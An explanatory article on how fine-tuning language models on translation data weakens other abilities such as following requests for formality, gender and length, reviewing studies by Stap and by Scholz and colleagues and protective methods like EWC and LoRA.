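# How fine-tuning language models on task data weakens their other abilities, and how the loss grows with the amount of data

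## What is fine-tuning, and what does it mean for a model to lose abilities?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, more specific dataset. A company that wants a model to translate contracts or write database queries collects examples of that work and trains an existing model on them, which costs far less than training one from scratch. The model usually gets better at the task, but its other abilities can get worse, including ones that nobody meant to change. Researchers call this loss forgetting. For example, *The Fine-Tuning Paradox* (Stap, Hasler and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning on translations made models better translators overall but worse at matching the formal or informal tone of examples in the prompt.

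### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. To write, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

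Developers first pretrain a model on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of ordinary text, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question, as in a list. To get a translation, a user writes a prompt whose most likely continuation is a translation, such as "English:" and a sentence, then "German:" on a new line. Developers don't teach the model this format as a task. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) attributes the ability to bits of bilingual text that appear in the pretraining data by accident.

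Instruction tuning is a kind of fine-tuning that trains a model on requests and good responses to them, so that it follows requests in ordinary language. A model may therefore have been through several rounds of fine-tuning before someone fine-tunes it again, and it could then lose abilities it gained in any of those rounds.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The commonest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given example answers token by token. Each example has a prompt *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y₁, y₂, … yₙ*. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write as the negative log-probability of the answer:

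L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Here p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability the model gives the second answer token, given the prompt and the first answer token. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1, so the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the product rises to 0.36 and the loss falls to about 1.0. Pretraining uses the same sum as SFT, but over all the tokens of a text instead of only those in the answer.

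The loss is computed only from the fine-tuning examples. Any change to the parameters that makes the example answers more probable lowers the loss, regardless of how it affects the model's arithmetic or Japanese. Since the model uses the same weights for all of these tasks, side effects are to be expected.

In SFT, the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, never from tokens it generated itself, so researchers call SFT off-policy. On-policy training uses outputs sampled from the model being trained.

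### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's parameters. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, that means 175 billion numbers, and every task needs its own complete copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's parameters sit in weight matrices, grids of numbers by which a layer multiplies its input. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then computes with

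W + BA

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank, *r*, is small, and training adjusts r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and uses a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that width, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the 16,777,216 that full fine-tuning would train. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the trained parameters to about 0.01% of the whole model, partly by adapting only some of the matrices.

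B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and training begins from exactly the original model. After training, an engineer can add BA to W once, so that the finished model runs as fast as the original, and can subtract BA later to get the original back.

A model whose original weights are frozen can still forget, because it computes with W + BA, and adding BA can change every entry of W. The low rank restricts the form of the change but not its size. The size depends partly on a scaling factor in front of BA, which differs between studies. Hu and colleagues divide a constant by *r*. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) divides by the square root of *r*, because the original factor slows learning at high ranks. A comparison of low and high ranks needs to account for this factor to separate the effect of the number of trained parameters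 from the effect of training speed.

### Examples, steps and epochs

Training goes forward in update steps. For each step the computer takes a handful of examples, the batch, and calculates their average loss. It then works out the gradient, which gives for every trained parameter the direction and rate at which the loss changes. Each parameter moves a little way downhill:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

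The learning rate controls how far the parameters move in one step. Common optimisers rescale the gradient first, but the principle is the same. At a high rate, the model may learn the task, but its parameters may also move far enough to damage other abilities.

An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. The quantities hang together as follows:

update steps = distinct examples × epochs ÷ batch size

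One of Kalajdzievski's runs used 6,400 examples in batches of 32, which took 200 steps. The first row of the table shows that run, and the other rows show variations on it.

| Distinct examples | Epochs | Batch size | Update steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 1 | 32 | 200 |
| 3,200 | 2 | 32 | 200 |
| 6,400 | 2 | 32 | 400 |
| 6,400 | 1 | 64 | 100 |
| 12,800 | 1 | 64 | 200 |

So "more training" can mean more examples, more steps, or both. The second row has twice as many examples as the first but the same number of steps. The third has the same examples as the first but twice as many steps. In a one-epoch run at a fixed batch size, examples and steps rise together. Kalajdzievski's main experiments, for instance, ran for 260 steps at batch size 32 with no example repeated, which makes 8,320 examples. If a model has forgotten more by the end of such a run than at the middle, we can't tell from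 that run alone whether the new examples or the extra updates caused it. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to repeat a small dataset for as many steps as the large one takes.

Most training runs lower the learning rate as they go, so a model saved 10,000 examples into a long run differs from one trained on 10,000 examples in total. Examples also vary in length. A pair of sentences may be fifty tokens long and a worked solution to a mathematics problem several thousand, so the number of examples is a poor basis for comparing tasks.

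### A sentence with two right translations

Much of the research on forgetting concerns translation. Translation models are usually trained on parallel data, which consists of pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. Some pairs come from professional translations, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament, and many more from automatic searches of multilingual websites. English and German have millions of these pairs, while many languages have a few thousand or fewer. Monolingual data, which is text in one language, is far more plentiful and makes up most pretraining data.

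German has two words for "you" when speaking to one person, the formal *Sie* and the informal *du*, so an English sentence often has two right translations. Nădejde, Currey and colleagues (2022), in *CoCoA-MT*, a dataset for testing whether a system can produce the one that the user wants, give this example:

- English: Are you sure?
- Formal German: Sind Sie sich sicher?
- Informal German: Bist du dir sicher?

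With an instruction-tuned model, the user can ask for a level of formality in the prompt. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tests an instruction of this kind. A complete prompt might be: "Translate into German. Use informal register. Are you sure?" The right answer is then *Bist du dir sicher?* The formal sentence would be good German, but it would be wrong because it doesn't follow the instruction. Researchers use the term "formality control" for producing the version that matches the instruction or the examples.

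A base model has had no training in following instructions, so the user shows it what to do with examples. The prompt opens with several English sentences, each followed by an informal German translation. One pair might be "Could you provide your first name please?" and *Könntest du bitte deinen Vornamen angeben?* The prompt ends with "Are you sure?" and a blank for the German. If the model picks up the pattern, it fills the blank with the *du* form. This is called in-context learning. The model adapts to the examples without changing its parameters, so the effect doesn't carry over to the next prompt. A "5-shot" prompt contains five examples. According to Stap, five typically gives the best balance between translation quality and compute, since further examples use more compute but improve quality little.

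In an ordinary fine-tuning dataset for translation, the same sentence, "Are you sure?", is paired with one German translation, say the formal one. The SFT loss falls as that translation becomes more probable. Since probabilities add up to one, all other outputs, including the informal translation, must together become less probable. Nothing in the pair shows that a user might have asked for the informal version. Thousands of such pairs train the model to translate but give it no practice in choosing a tone on request.

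COMET, the usual score for translation quality, would not necessarily show the difference. It doesn't take the user's request as input, so a fluent translation in the wrong tone can score well. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) introduced COMET in *COMET*. It is a trained model that takes in the source sentence, the machine's translation and a human reference translation, turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and predicts the score a human judge would give. Its training data are human judgements, many of them from the yearly competitions between translation systems. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) also describes a version that doesn't use the reference. Higher scores are better, and common versions give scores between roughly 0 and 1, which some papers multiply by 100. COMET matches human judgements more closely than BLEU, an older score that counts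 the words and short phrases a translation shares with the reference.

### What counts as forgetting

Forgetting is a drop, after fine-tuning, in an ability that the model had before. In its simplest form the measurement is a subtraction, on a test of something that the training data does not target:

change = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

A negative change in accuracy after fine-tuning means forgetting. Suppose a model gets the requested tone right in 90 of 100 sentences before fine-tuning on parallel data, and in 75 afterwards. The change is −15 percentage points, even if the model's COMET score has gone up. Joshi and colleagues calculate this change for the average accuracy over a range of older abilities. They also calculate the change on the new task, which they hope is positive.

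Subtracting a model's score after fine-tuning from its score before measures a loss only if the model had the ability to begin with, and was not just guessing. The earlier score must come from the same model immediately before the fine-tuning being studied, which may be a base model in one experiment and an instruction-tuned model in another. Both tests must also use the same prompts, since a model's score can depend a good deal on how a question is worded. An average across abilities can hide a large drop in one behind small gains in others, which is one reason researchers have developed finer measures. A lower score also does not show whether the model has lost the ability or merely stopped using it.

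In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the seventeen sums with one (1 + 1, 2 + 1 and so on) and then the sums with two. The network lost the first set almost as soon as it began learning the second. They called this catastrophic interference, though a severe loss is now more commonly called "catastrophic forgetting". Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in network models of human memory. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that both papers gave the same probable cause, the single set of shared weights that also lets a network generalise. The problem returned with language models because fine-tuning an existing model became the normal way to build a new one, and a pretrained model has many more abilities to lose than those early networks had.

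## Which translation abilities did base models lose after fine-tuning on parallel data?

In *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, the study that raised the question, base models trained on parallel data got worse at keeping to a requested tone, translating technical text with the help of examples, and using earlier sentences to work out what a pronoun refers to. Their general translation quality improved, and their handling of idioms improved or stayed level. Stap and colleagues presented the study at ACL, the main yearly conference on computational linguistics, and Stap also describes it in a doctoral thesis defended in November 2025.

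The study tested whether fine-tuning on parallel data would remove the advantages language models had over older translation systems. Those systems learned only from parallel data and translated one sentence at a time. They tended to use whatever tone was most common in that data, and they often translated idioms word for word. Language models handled tone and idioms better, and could also take a whole document into account.

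### The training runs

The team used two families of base models from 2023: Meta's LLaMA, in sizes of 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, and Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, in sizes of 7 and 40 billion. They fine-tuned each model to translate in six directions at once, from German, Russian and Chinese into English and from English into each of them.

The first training set had 89,000 pairs of news text by human translators, taken from the 2017 to 2020 editions of WMT, a yearly translation competition. The second had 1.4 million pairs, mostly web text, which the team filtered with an Amazon model that predicts how a human would rate a translation. Each set had the same number of pairs for each translation direction, so the first had about 15,000 per direction.

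Models of up to 40 billion parameters were fully fine-tuned. LLaMA-65B was fine-tuned with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. Only the three smaller LLaMA models were trained on the web data, because of the cost. Every training prompt consisted of a line such as "Translate this from English to German:" followed by one sentence and its translation, with no worked examples.

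The team measured general quality on the WMT 2022 test set, which mixes news, e-commerce, social media and conversation, with no examples in the prompt. From English to German, LLaMA-7B's COMET score rose from 0.816 to 0.831 after training on the human-written pairs and to 0.856 after training on the web pairs. Scores often peaked early and then fell slightly with human-written data, but generally kept rising with web data up to 1.4 million pairs. The best web-trained model beat the best one trained on human translations in 15 of 18 comparisons. Stap attributes this to the range of topics, since the web data resembles the mixed test set more closely than news does.

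For each of the three weakened abilities, the table gives one drop that Stap highlights from a larger set of curves.

| Ability | Test | Model | Before | After 18,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal tone, English to German (accuracy) | CoCoA-MT, 5-shot | LLaMA-7B | 0.982 | 0.862 |
| Technical text, English to Russian (COMET) | TICO-19, 5-shot | LLaMA-7B | 0.8308 | 0.8234 |
| Pronouns that need earlier sentences (accuracy) | ctxpro, no examples | Falcon-40B | 0.91 | 0.85 |

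### Keeping to a requested tone

The German test in CoCoA-MT has 600 English sentences from online chats, phone conversations and simulated customer-support calls. Professional translators wrote a formal and an informal version of each, and marked the words that make it formal or informal. IWSLT's *Special Task on Formality Control for Spoken Language Translation*, the announcement of a 2022 competition that used the dataset, gives the example "Do you like Legos?", followed by a second question. The marked words are *Magst du* and *Hast du* in the informal version, and *Mögen Sie* and *Haben Sie* in the formal one.

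Nădejde and colleagues label a machine translation informal if it contains at least one of the marked informal phrases and none of the formal ones, and formal in the opposite case. The score is then

accuracy = outputs with the requested label ÷ outputs with either label

Translations that mix informal and formal address, such as *Magst du* with *Haben Sie*, get no label and are left out of the accuracy calculation, as are translations that avoid addressing anyone. The accuracy therefore can't show whether fine-tuning made a model mix the two forms more often. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, which used the test on a newer model, Gemma-3-27B, in 2026, excludes the same translations.

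Stap's prompts contained five example translations in the desired tone. For each test sentence, a search program picked the examples with the most similar English sentences. The team also tried asking for the tone in words, but this worked less well with these base models.

LLaMA-7B's 12-point fall on informal requests is too large to be chance, which would rarely move the score on a test of this size by more than about four points. The scoring method may exaggerate the fall slightly. When Nădejde and colleagues compared the method's labels with those of human judges on translations from two commercial systems, it recognised 86% of the formal German translations but only 68% of the informal ones. It therefore leaves out informal translations more often, which lowers the informal score. If the same rates held for LLaMA-7B, its real accuracy would have fallen ten points, from about 0.99 to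 0.89.

On the human-written data, accuracy fell further for informal requests than for formal ones, and Stap suggests that the training data leaned towards formal language. News articles seldom address the reader with the informal *du*. Wicks and Post (2023) provide independent evidence in *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*. They found about seven formal uses for every informal one in WMT news test sets from 2019 to 2022, years that overlap with the training data.

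Web data produced a different pattern. Training LLaMA-7B on 89,000 or 178,000 web pairs lowered accuracy by as much as 0.198 for formal requests and 0.11 for informal ones. A result from Nădejde and colleagues may help to explain this. They trained an ordinary translation system on 20 million pairs from ParaCrawl, a collection that also went into Stap's web data. When no tone was requested, 59% of the system's labelled translations of chats and phone calls were informal, while 82.5% of those from customer support were formal. So the web data doesn't push every translation towards the formal *Sie*. Fine-tuning may instead pull a model towards the tone that is usual in its training data for each kind of sentence, and make it less able to follow the examples in the prompt when they call for a different tone. This explanation fits both datasets, but it is only an inference from the averages.

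COMET scores on the CoCoA-MT sentences stayed fairly level while accuracy fell, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. COMET doesn't take the user's request as input, and the formal and informal references are nearly identical, since the translators changed only what the tone required. Wicks and Post found COMET similarly insensitive with the commercial system DeepL. Giving DeepL the preceding sentences raised its accuracy on German formality from 44.0% to 53.6%, but its COMET score on those sentences stayed at 0.32.

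### Technical text with examples in the prompt

The team used TICO-19, a set of texts about COVID-19, for Russian and Chinese, and legal and medical texts for German. Each prompt again included the five most similar sentences available, along with their translations, which can show a model how terms are translated in that field.

These losses are small. LLaMA-7B dropped by 0.0074 COMET from English to Russian after 18,000 pairs, while its general quality in the same direction rose by about 0.025 at its best point on the human-written data, more than three times as much. The largest loss Stap quantifies is 0.022, from English to Chinese, after training on 178,000 web pairs.

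This 5-shot score could drop only slightly even if the model has lost much of its ability to use examples, because the score also reflects how well the model translates without them. Suppose a model scores 0.80 with no examples and 0.83 with five before fine-tuning, then 0.82 and 0.823 after. The 5-shot score has fallen by only 0.007, but the benefit of the examples has shrunk from 0.03 to 0.003. The score may also fall when the model uses examples as well as before but has become worse at technical language after fine-tuning on news. Stap found that scores fell more gradually with the web data and attributes this to its wider range of topics, which suggests that subject matter accounts for at least part of the loss.

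### Pronouns that depend on earlier sentences

The German sentence *Sie ist in der Küche* means "She is in the kitchen" if it is about a woman and "It is in the kitchen" if it is about a lamp, since *Lampe* is a feminine noun. A translator has to look back at earlier sentences to see which is meant. Wicks and Post collected cases like this from film and television subtitles in a dataset called ctxpro, using software that links each pronoun to its noun. Stap took 2,000 German and 2,000 Russian passages from it, averaging about ten sentences each. A translation counts as correct if the expected English word appears anywhere in it.

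Falcon-40B's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.85. For comparison, Wicks and Post found that DeepL, translating from German, got 61.0% right when it saw only the sentence with the pronoun and 74.1% when it also saw up to five earlier sentences. From Russian, the figures were 55.4% and 71.6%. Context therefore raised DeepL's accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Even without context, DeepL got more than half right, probably because the sentence itself often gives a clue (something that talks is usually alive). The samples and the amount of context differ from Stap's, so the comparison is rough, but Falcon-40B's six-point loss looks like a partial weakening of its ability to use context.

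The scoring rule leaves some doubt about which ability weakened. "It" is so common that a scorer searching ten sentences for the word will find it in many translations that got the tested pronoun wrong. Wicks and Post avoided this by scoring only the last sentence of the output. The rule can also make a model look worse at using context than it is. Stap tried some of the other ctxpro tests, from English into other languages, but dropped them because the models often translated only some of the sentences. A model trained on single sentences might well stop early, and if it stops before the pronoun, the test counts an error. Some of the fall could therefore come from unfinished translations, which are a real fault but a different one from misreading the context.

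### Idioms

The German idiom *ins Gras beißen* literally means "to bite into the grass", but it is used to mean "to die". To test how well models translate such idioms, the team built a new dataset, IdiomsInCtx-MT, in which professional translators translated idioms together with the sentences around them. The tests covered German to English and Russian to English, with 1,000 passages in each direction and no examples in the prompt.

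Besides COMET, Stap reports two scores for the idiom itself. LitTER checks the translation against a list of words that indicate a literal translation, such as "grass" in the example, so lower is better. MWEScore measures how few edits separate the model's version of the idiom from a human one, so higher is better. Both scores improved or held steady during fine-tuning. COMET rose for the first one to three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and then levelled off or slipped.

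Stap attributes the improvement on idioms to the models being weak at them before fine-tuning, which left room to improve. The training data may also have helped, since human translators render idioms by their meaning, whereas training on sentence pairs doesn't reward a model for following examples in a prompt. The team focused on LLaMA-65B for the idiom test because it was their strongest model. It was also the one trained with QLoRA, so comparing idioms with the other abilities partly compares training methods.

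The results also differ by prompt format. General quality and idioms, which did not decline, were tested with the bare instruction used in training. The tone and technical tests added five examples to that instruction, and the pronoun test used ten sentences instead of one. The models may have adapted to short prompts containing one sentence and become worse at anything else. If so, the format of the training prompts caused the loss as much as the translations in them did, though the loss matters just as much to a user who needs examples or long documents.

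### What the correlations with dataset size mean

For each of the six weakened abilities, Stap reports a negative correlation between the score and the number of training pairs, so scores tended to be lower after training on more pairs.

| Ability | Human-written data (up to 89,000 pairs) | Web data (up to 1.4 million pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Requested tone | −0.46 | −0.58 |
| Technical text | −0.27 | −0.33 |
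| Pronouns that need context | −0.55 | −0.49 |

These are Spearman correlations, which depend only on order. The calculation ranks the dataset sizes from smallest to largest, ranks the scores in the same way, and compares the two rankings. If there are *n* points without ties, and *d* is the difference between a point's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the scores rise at every step and −1 if they fall at every step, no matter how far. Here are three invented sets of accuracies, for a model before training and after 18,000, 36,000, 54,000, 71,000 and 89,000 pairs:

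| Accuracies | ρ |
|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | −1 |
| 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | −1 |
| 0.98, 0.85, 0.87, 0.84, 0.88, 0.86 | −0.26 |

The first model has the same correlation as the second, although the first loses most of its ability immediately and the second declines at an increasing rate. The third model's correlation is also negative, even though its score drops once and then fluctuates without declining further. A correlation like the −0.27 for technical text could therefore arise without any steady decline, if the calculation includes the models before fine-tuning. Determining the shape of the curve requires the scores themselves and a fitted formula, which other researchers have since supplied for other tasks.

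Pooling models can also weaken the correlation between dataset size and score. Suppose model A scores 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 at three increasing dataset sizes, and model B scores 0.85, 0.84 and 0.83. Each model has a rank correlation of −1 on its own, but the pooled correlation is −0.48 because model A scores higher than model B at every size. Stap's −0.46 for tone combines models and both kinds of request, so it could reflect a perfectly regular decline in every model, or a steep decline in some and none in others.

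Stap reports a p-value below 0.001 for each of these correlations, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so strong. The usual calculation assumes that the data points are independent, but many of these come from the same model at successive stages of training. A model that has dropped at one stage will probably still be low at the next, so the p-values understate the uncertainty.

### More examples or more training steps?

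The dataset sizes correspond to checkpoints from a single one-epoch training run for each model, so "18,000 pairs" means a model about a fifth of the way through the 89,000. At a batch size of 128, that is roughly 140 of 695 update steps. Examples and steps increase together in any one-epoch run, so we can't tell from these results which of them causes the losses.

The learning rate also changed during the run, rising for the first 3% of the steps and then falling along a cosine curve. If it ended at zero, as it usually does on this schedule, the first 18,000 pairs got about 36% of the run's total learning rate, summed over the steps, and the last 18,000 got less than 2%. The final pairs could hardly change the parameters, whatever they contained. A curve that flattens towards 89,000 pairs would therefore not be evidence that the model had no more abilities to lose.

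The learning rate schedule also makes it unfair to compare the two training sets at the same number of pairs. The 89,000th pair comes at the end of the human-written run, when the learning rate is close to zero, but only about 6% of the way through the web run, when the rate is near its peak.

Losses also appeared in runs that finished their schedules, so they aren't a side effect of stopping a run halfway. LLaMA-7B's drops of up to 0.198 in tone came from separate runs on 89,000 and 178,000 web pairs, which served as baselines for testing whether adding monolingual data protects the abilities. In those runs, its score on the pronoun test fell by up to 0.073 when translating from German and 0.075 from Russian.

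The study's best-supported finding is that the abilities were already weaker at the first checkpoint, after 18,000 pairs in total, or about 3,000 per direction. The loss may well begin earlier, since the study has no measurements between zero and 18,000 pairs. The evidence that the loss then grows with more data is weaker, because it comes from pooled correlations in which the number of examples, the number of steps and the learning rate all change at once.

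### How widely the findings apply

Stap reports the same trends at every size from 7 to 65 billion parameters, so within these families, using a larger model did not prevent the losses. The team tested tone only in translations into German and pronouns only in translations into English, and notes that the results may not apply to languages with little training data. All of the models are base models from 2023.

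The thesis presents the same experiments again, so it isn't a replication. Other support is indirect. Slator's *From AI Translation to AI Localization With Unbabel's Open-Weight Tower+* covers a family of models with 2, 9 and 72 billion parameters that the translation company Unbabel released in June 2025. Unbabel's researchers designed them to address a similar problem, in which fine-tuning for translation had been improving translation but weakening models' ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. These abilities are broader than the ones Stap and colleagues measured, and a base model barely has them.

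## Do instruction-tuned models still follow requests about formality, gender and length?

Instruction-tuned models can lose most of their ability to follow such requests when they are fine-tuned on plain translations. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish-English examples. Its translations improved slightly, but it almost stopped responding to requests for a formal tone, a particular grammatical gender or a shorter text. Some protective methods largely preserved the model's general abilities but not its ability to follow these requests, so general benchmarks alone would have missed the loss.

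Scholz and colleagues work at AppTek, a language technology company, and at RWTH Aachen University. Stap and colleagues had used base models and shown the tone with five examples in the prompt. Scholz and colleagues instead stated the request in words, without examples, because people usually ask an instruction-tuned model for a formal translation this way.

### The training runs

The team first screened eleven protective methods on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. In 95 runs with different settings, the model was trained to translate into English from Amharic, Arabic or Spanish, with about a million pairs per language. Standard fine-tuning (SFT without protection) raised COMET, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 25.9 points for Amharic, 8.5 for Arabic and 4.9 for Spanish. The average over eight general benchmarks fell by 6.3, 8.1 and 7.0 points, respectively, so the model lost the least when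 trained on Amharic, where it improved by far the most. The team could not measure whether the 1B model forgot how to follow requests about translations, because it followed them too poorly before fine-tuning.

The main experiment therefore used the 8B model. One set of runs trained it on a million Spanish-English examples and another on a million Arabic-English examples, with each million split evenly between the two translation directions. Half of the examples were single sentences, and half were several consecutive sentences joined together. Each run made one pass through the data, which takes 15,625 steps at a batch size of 64. The training prompts were translation requests that did not mention tone, gender or length.

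### How the team scored the three controls

The formality test was CoCoA-MT, in Spanish and German. One of its sentences is "I am with you there, what is your favorite movie?" Asked for a formal Spanish translation, the original model wrote *con usted* for "with you" and *su película* for "your movie", both formal. After standard fine-tuning, it wrote the informal *contigo* and *tu película*.

A model that ignores the request scores about 50% on this test, so that is the lowest meaningful score. For example, if it writes the same translations both times and 40% of them are formal, it gets 40% on the formal requests and 60% on the informal ones. Nădejde and colleagues point out that the two accuracies always add up to 100% for a system that takes no requests. Translations without a label again don't count, so the original model's Spanish scores are based on only 359 of 600 translations for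 formal requests and 252 of 600 for informal ones.

The gender test comes from *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of Wikipedia sentences that each exist in a masculine and a feminine version. One sentence begins "Having served his apprenticeship Crookall became a master painter", and its Spanish translation has *maestro pintor*, the masculine form. Scholz and colleagues asked for the opposite gender to the one the source suggests, so here the model would have to make Crookall a woman and write something like *maestra pintora*. The scoring program marks an output wrong if it contains any word that occurs only in the reference translation with the wrong gender, and right otherwise.

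A model that ignores the request can therefore still get a point if it happens to avoid the listed words. The request is also unusual because it contradicts the source. The test shows whether an instruction can override the model's habits, but a model that fails it might still choose the requested form when the source leaves the gender open. Currey and colleagues found that the scoring program agreed reasonably well with human judges on another part of the dataset, but on the paired sentences used here, the judges disagreed with one another too often for their ratings to be used to check the program.

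For length, the model translated general texts three times: with no length request, with a request for fewer characters than the original, and with a request for more. The score is the share of translations that were shorter or longer, as requested, than the model's translation without the request. It measures whether the request changed the length in the right direction, not whether the translation met the stated limit.

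### What standard fine-tuning did

On Spanish, COMET rose from 86.0 to 87.0, but the general average fell from 66.8 to 55.8 and the average of the three controls (formality, gender and length) fell from 71.1 to 32.3. On Arabic, COMET rose from 84.4 to 86.7, while the general average fell to 58.5 and the control average fell from 66.8 to 28.9. The Arabic control average covers only gender and length because CoCoA-MT has no Arabic.

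The fine-tuned model's control average of 32.3 is almost half the original score, but close to what a model would get by ignoring every request. Its formality score fell from 86.6 to 56.1, near the floor of 50. Its gender score fell from 51.5 to 17.8, which is probably also near the floor, since most of the other fine-tuned models scored between 16 and 20. Its length score fell from 75.3 to 22.9. The original model's translations averaged 0.94 times the length of the source when it was asked for a shorter text and 1.35 times when asked for a longer one. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.99 and 1.01.

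Two of the eight benchmarks accounted for more than half of the 11-point fall in general ability. Scores fell from 61.5 to 36.4 on DROP, which tests reading comprehension, and from 78.7 to 53.0 on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions such as formatting rules. Scores on the two coding tests fell by only about three points each.

### Methods that hold the model to a reference

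Each protective method constrains the model using additional data that represents the abilities to keep, a model's outputs on the translation data, or the original parameters. The table shows Spanish results for the original model and eight of the runs. The length column averages the scores for shorter and longer translations. The paper doesn't list a formality score for the run with reworded control examples, so the score here is inferred from that run's average.

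| Training | General | Formality | Gender | Length | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.8 | 86.6 | 51.5 | 75.3 | 71.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 55.8 | 56.1 | 17.8 | 22.9 | 32.3 |
| General examples mixed in | 60.0 | 59.5 | 19.2 | 24.9 | 34.5 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 65.1 | 55.5 | 18.2 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Penalty on changed outputs (KL) | 57.8 | 56.0 | 17.9 | 22.4 | 32.1 |
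| LoRA | 61.3 | 59.1 | 16.4 | 24.0 | 33.2 |
| Selective Projection Decay | 60.2 | 72.0 | 38.5 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Control and general examples mixed in | 60.6 | 95.1 | 78.4 | 27.5 | 67.0 |
| The same, with control examples reworded | 60.9 | 57.5 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 33.7 |

The fine-tuned models in the table all scored between 86.8 and 87.0 on COMET, so differences in translation quality hardly affect the comparison.

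**Elastic Weight Consolidation.** Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed this method, EWC for short, at DeepMind. It adds a penalty to the loss that grows as parameters move away from their old values:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of parameter *i*, and θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the old abilities depend on that parameter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important parameters. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the network couldn't learn the new task properly when the penalty was equally strong for all parameters.

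To estimate Fᵢ, an engineer runs the original model on examples of the old abilities, calculates how steeply the log-probability of each answer changes with parameter *i*, squares this slope and averages the squares. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025), which applies EWC to a Google model, uses academic questions as the examples. Scholz and colleagues used 10,000 examples from Tülu 3, an open collection of instructions on subjects including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They set λ to 1,000, so moving a parameter by 0.01 adds 500 × Fᵢ × 0.0001 to the loss. That is 0.05 if Fᵢ is 1 but only 0.00005 if Fᵢ is 0.001, so unimportant parameters can move with little penalty.

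EWC protected general abilities better than any other method. The general average fell by only 1.7 points on Spanish and 0.7 on Arabic, but the control averages, 35.3 and 32.7, were only three to four points above standard fine-tuning. The small gain on Spanish is doubtful because it comes entirely from requests about length. When asked for longer translations, the EWC model wrote more long ones, but their COMET score was 74.3, compared with 83.7 after standard fine-tuning. When asked for shorter translations, it produced slightly longer ones on average than with no request at all.

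The Spanish EWC model scored 72.1 on IFEval, a general test of instruction following, not far below the original model's 78.7. But its formality score was no better than after standard fine-tuning. A developer who checked only IFEval would have concluded that the model still followed most instructions.

**Penalties and filters based on outputs.** The KL method penalises the model when its next-token probabilities on the translation examples differ from those of the original model. Three related methods change how much individual tokens count in the loss, for example by leaving out those to which the original model gives the lowest probability. None of the four raised the Spanish control average above 32.5. They compare outputs only on plain translation prompts, so they put no direct limit on how the model responds when a prompt also specifies a tone. One of the three token methods had almost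 no effect, because it leaves out only tokens that the model gives a low probability while giving another token a high one, and there was fewer than one such token per batch.

**Staying near the original parameters.** LoRA kept the general average at 61.3 but scored only 33.2 on the controls. Freezing the lowest four layers helped with neither. Selective Projection Decay (SPD) did better. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, designed it to pull a layer back only when its movement has stopped being useful. At each step it calculates, for each layer,

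c = −g · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ − θ₀ is the layer's total movement since the start and g is the current gradient, so −g points in the direction that lowers the loss. If c is positive, moving further the same way would lower the loss, and SPD leaves the layer alone. If c is negative, moving further would raise the loss, and SPD pulls the layer back after the normal update:

θ ← θ − λ × r × (θ − θ₀)

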